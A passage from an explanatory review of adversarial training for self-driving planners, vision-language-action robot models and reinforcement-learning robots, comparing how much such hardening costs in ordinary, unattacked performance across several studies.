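| VAD, four standard kinds of adversarial training | 1.14–1.28 | 1.42–1.48 |
| VAD, module-wise | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Standard adversarial training made VAD worse both with and without the attack. The newer method made a reasonable trade-off for UniAD, but for VAD it increased error by 0.35 meters without an attack and reduced it by 0.11 meters under attack. The method also reduced planning error by an average of 0.15 meters under natural noise, such as snow, frost or grain added to the images, whereas the autumn drives showed no such benefit. A closed-loop test in CARLA included no unattacked drives by the hardened systems, so the training's effect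 on actual driving without an attack is unknown.

Adversarial training appears to harm normal performance less in a large pretrained model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) hardened OpenVLA, a robot-arm model, by retraining only the part that processes images. This part learned to closely match the original's output for a clean image, whether or not an adversarial patch was added. In simulation, the average failure rate without a patch rose from 25.3% to 26.8%. It fell from 46.7% to 27.2% with a random patch and from 100% to 65.8% with one designed to mislead the model.

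The hardened model therefore handled a meaningless distraction almost as well as a clean scene, but it still failed on most tasks under attack, and 91% of the time on the longest ones. *VLAGuard* (2026) found that the same kind of training lowered everyday performance by 3.3 points, mainly because the ordinary model did better in its tests. It also planned 2,000 trials on a physical arm, but none tested a hardened model without an attack.

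### When hardening removes useful information

An average over standard tasks can hide a serious loss. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to withstand a colored spotlight aimed at the robot's workspace. Their simplest defense randomly changed the colors and sharpness of the training images. In a simulated set of object-handling tasks, this appeared not to reduce performance. The success rate in normal light rose from 89.4% to 89.8%. Under the spotlight attack, the defended model succeeded 93.2% of the time, while the ordinary model always failed.

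The model had learned to ignore color. When the researchers turned its images gray, it still succeeded 90.5% of the time, while the ordinary model's success rate fell to 10.0%. They then used a physical arm for two tasks, one of which required choosing between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. Their improved method, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness but does not change hue.

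| Training | Choosing by color, normal light | Choosing by color, attack | Color not needed, normal light | Color not needed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 21.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| Random colors | 48.8% | 37.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 67.5% |

With random colors, the arm did about as well as if it had picked a ball by chance, and 90% of its failures involved the wrong color. This is the kind of conditional error the 2021 study described, and it appeared only because the test included a task that depended on color. ChromaGuard avoided this error. On a second model, π0.5, ChromaGuard raised success under attack from 18.8% to 55.0%, but that model already confused the colors before hardening.

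The method that Watanabe and colleagues call adversarial training samples the changes at random, because searching for the worst one would take too much computing. Their result is therefore a warning about augmentation as much as about attacks. It also suggests limiting the harm by leaving out any variation that would change the correct action.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, searched for the worst error in the recorded actions instead, and kept the ordinary loss in the objective to protect performance without disturbances. On a physical arm with four kinds of disturbance, their model's success rate was 65.6 points higher than π0's after training on 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher with 100. These figures don't measure any loss of performance when there is no disturbance.

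### Robots trained by reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence for adversarial training on a physical robot comes from a walking humanoid. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a second network that could disturb the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground and its motors. Training penalized the attacker for each disturbance, so it learned to concentrate its attacks on vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase.

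In simulation, the adversarially trained policies succeeded 95.7% of the time under this attack, while policies trained with domain randomization or without disturbances failed every time. The physical tests consisted of 20 attempts on each kind of difficult ground, with no attacker.

| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
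| Adversarial training | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Across all the terrains, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the policy trained with domain randomization. It also followed speed commands slightly more accurately in undisturbed simulation. But when the attacker disturbed the robot at every step during training, the policy became too cautious and did worse in undisturbed conditions than the one trained with domain randomization. The physical tests compared two kinds of hardening with each other, not with a policy trained without disturbances.

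Other studies of reinforcement learning also found little or no loss of normal performance. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), increasing the attacks on a fixed schedule harmed performance under normal conditions, but adjusting them to the policy's progress largely preserved it. Scores went from 100.2 to 97.5 on one simulated robot and from 124.8 to 130.8 on another. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the best score without disturbances on four of five simulated tasks. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a driving policy trained against hostile traffic completed 77% of its route in normal traffic, compared with 67% for a policy trained with an earlier adversarial method. Most of this evidence comes from simulation, as do most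 of the robot-control defenses listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

The kind of disturbance probably explains much of the difference from the two Lechner studies. A push, a weak motor or an error in the ground map resembles something a walking robot will meet, so practice against it is useful even when nobody attacks. A precisely computed change of two brightness levels almost never occurs by chance, so resisting it brings no everyday benefit to offset the loss in ordinary performance. Reinforcement learning also lets a policy practice recovering, which training on fixed recordings does not.

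Engineers can also decide in advance how much performance without attacks they are willing to lose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formulates this as a search for the most robust network whose loss on unattacked inputs stays below a set limit. In the gesture results, if a designer requires 88% accuracy on new images, the best choice is the large vision transformer with weight perturbation, which resists 89.7% of attacks. Raising the requirement to 90% rules out every hardened network, and the most robust one left is the ordinary ResNet50, which resists only 2.3%.
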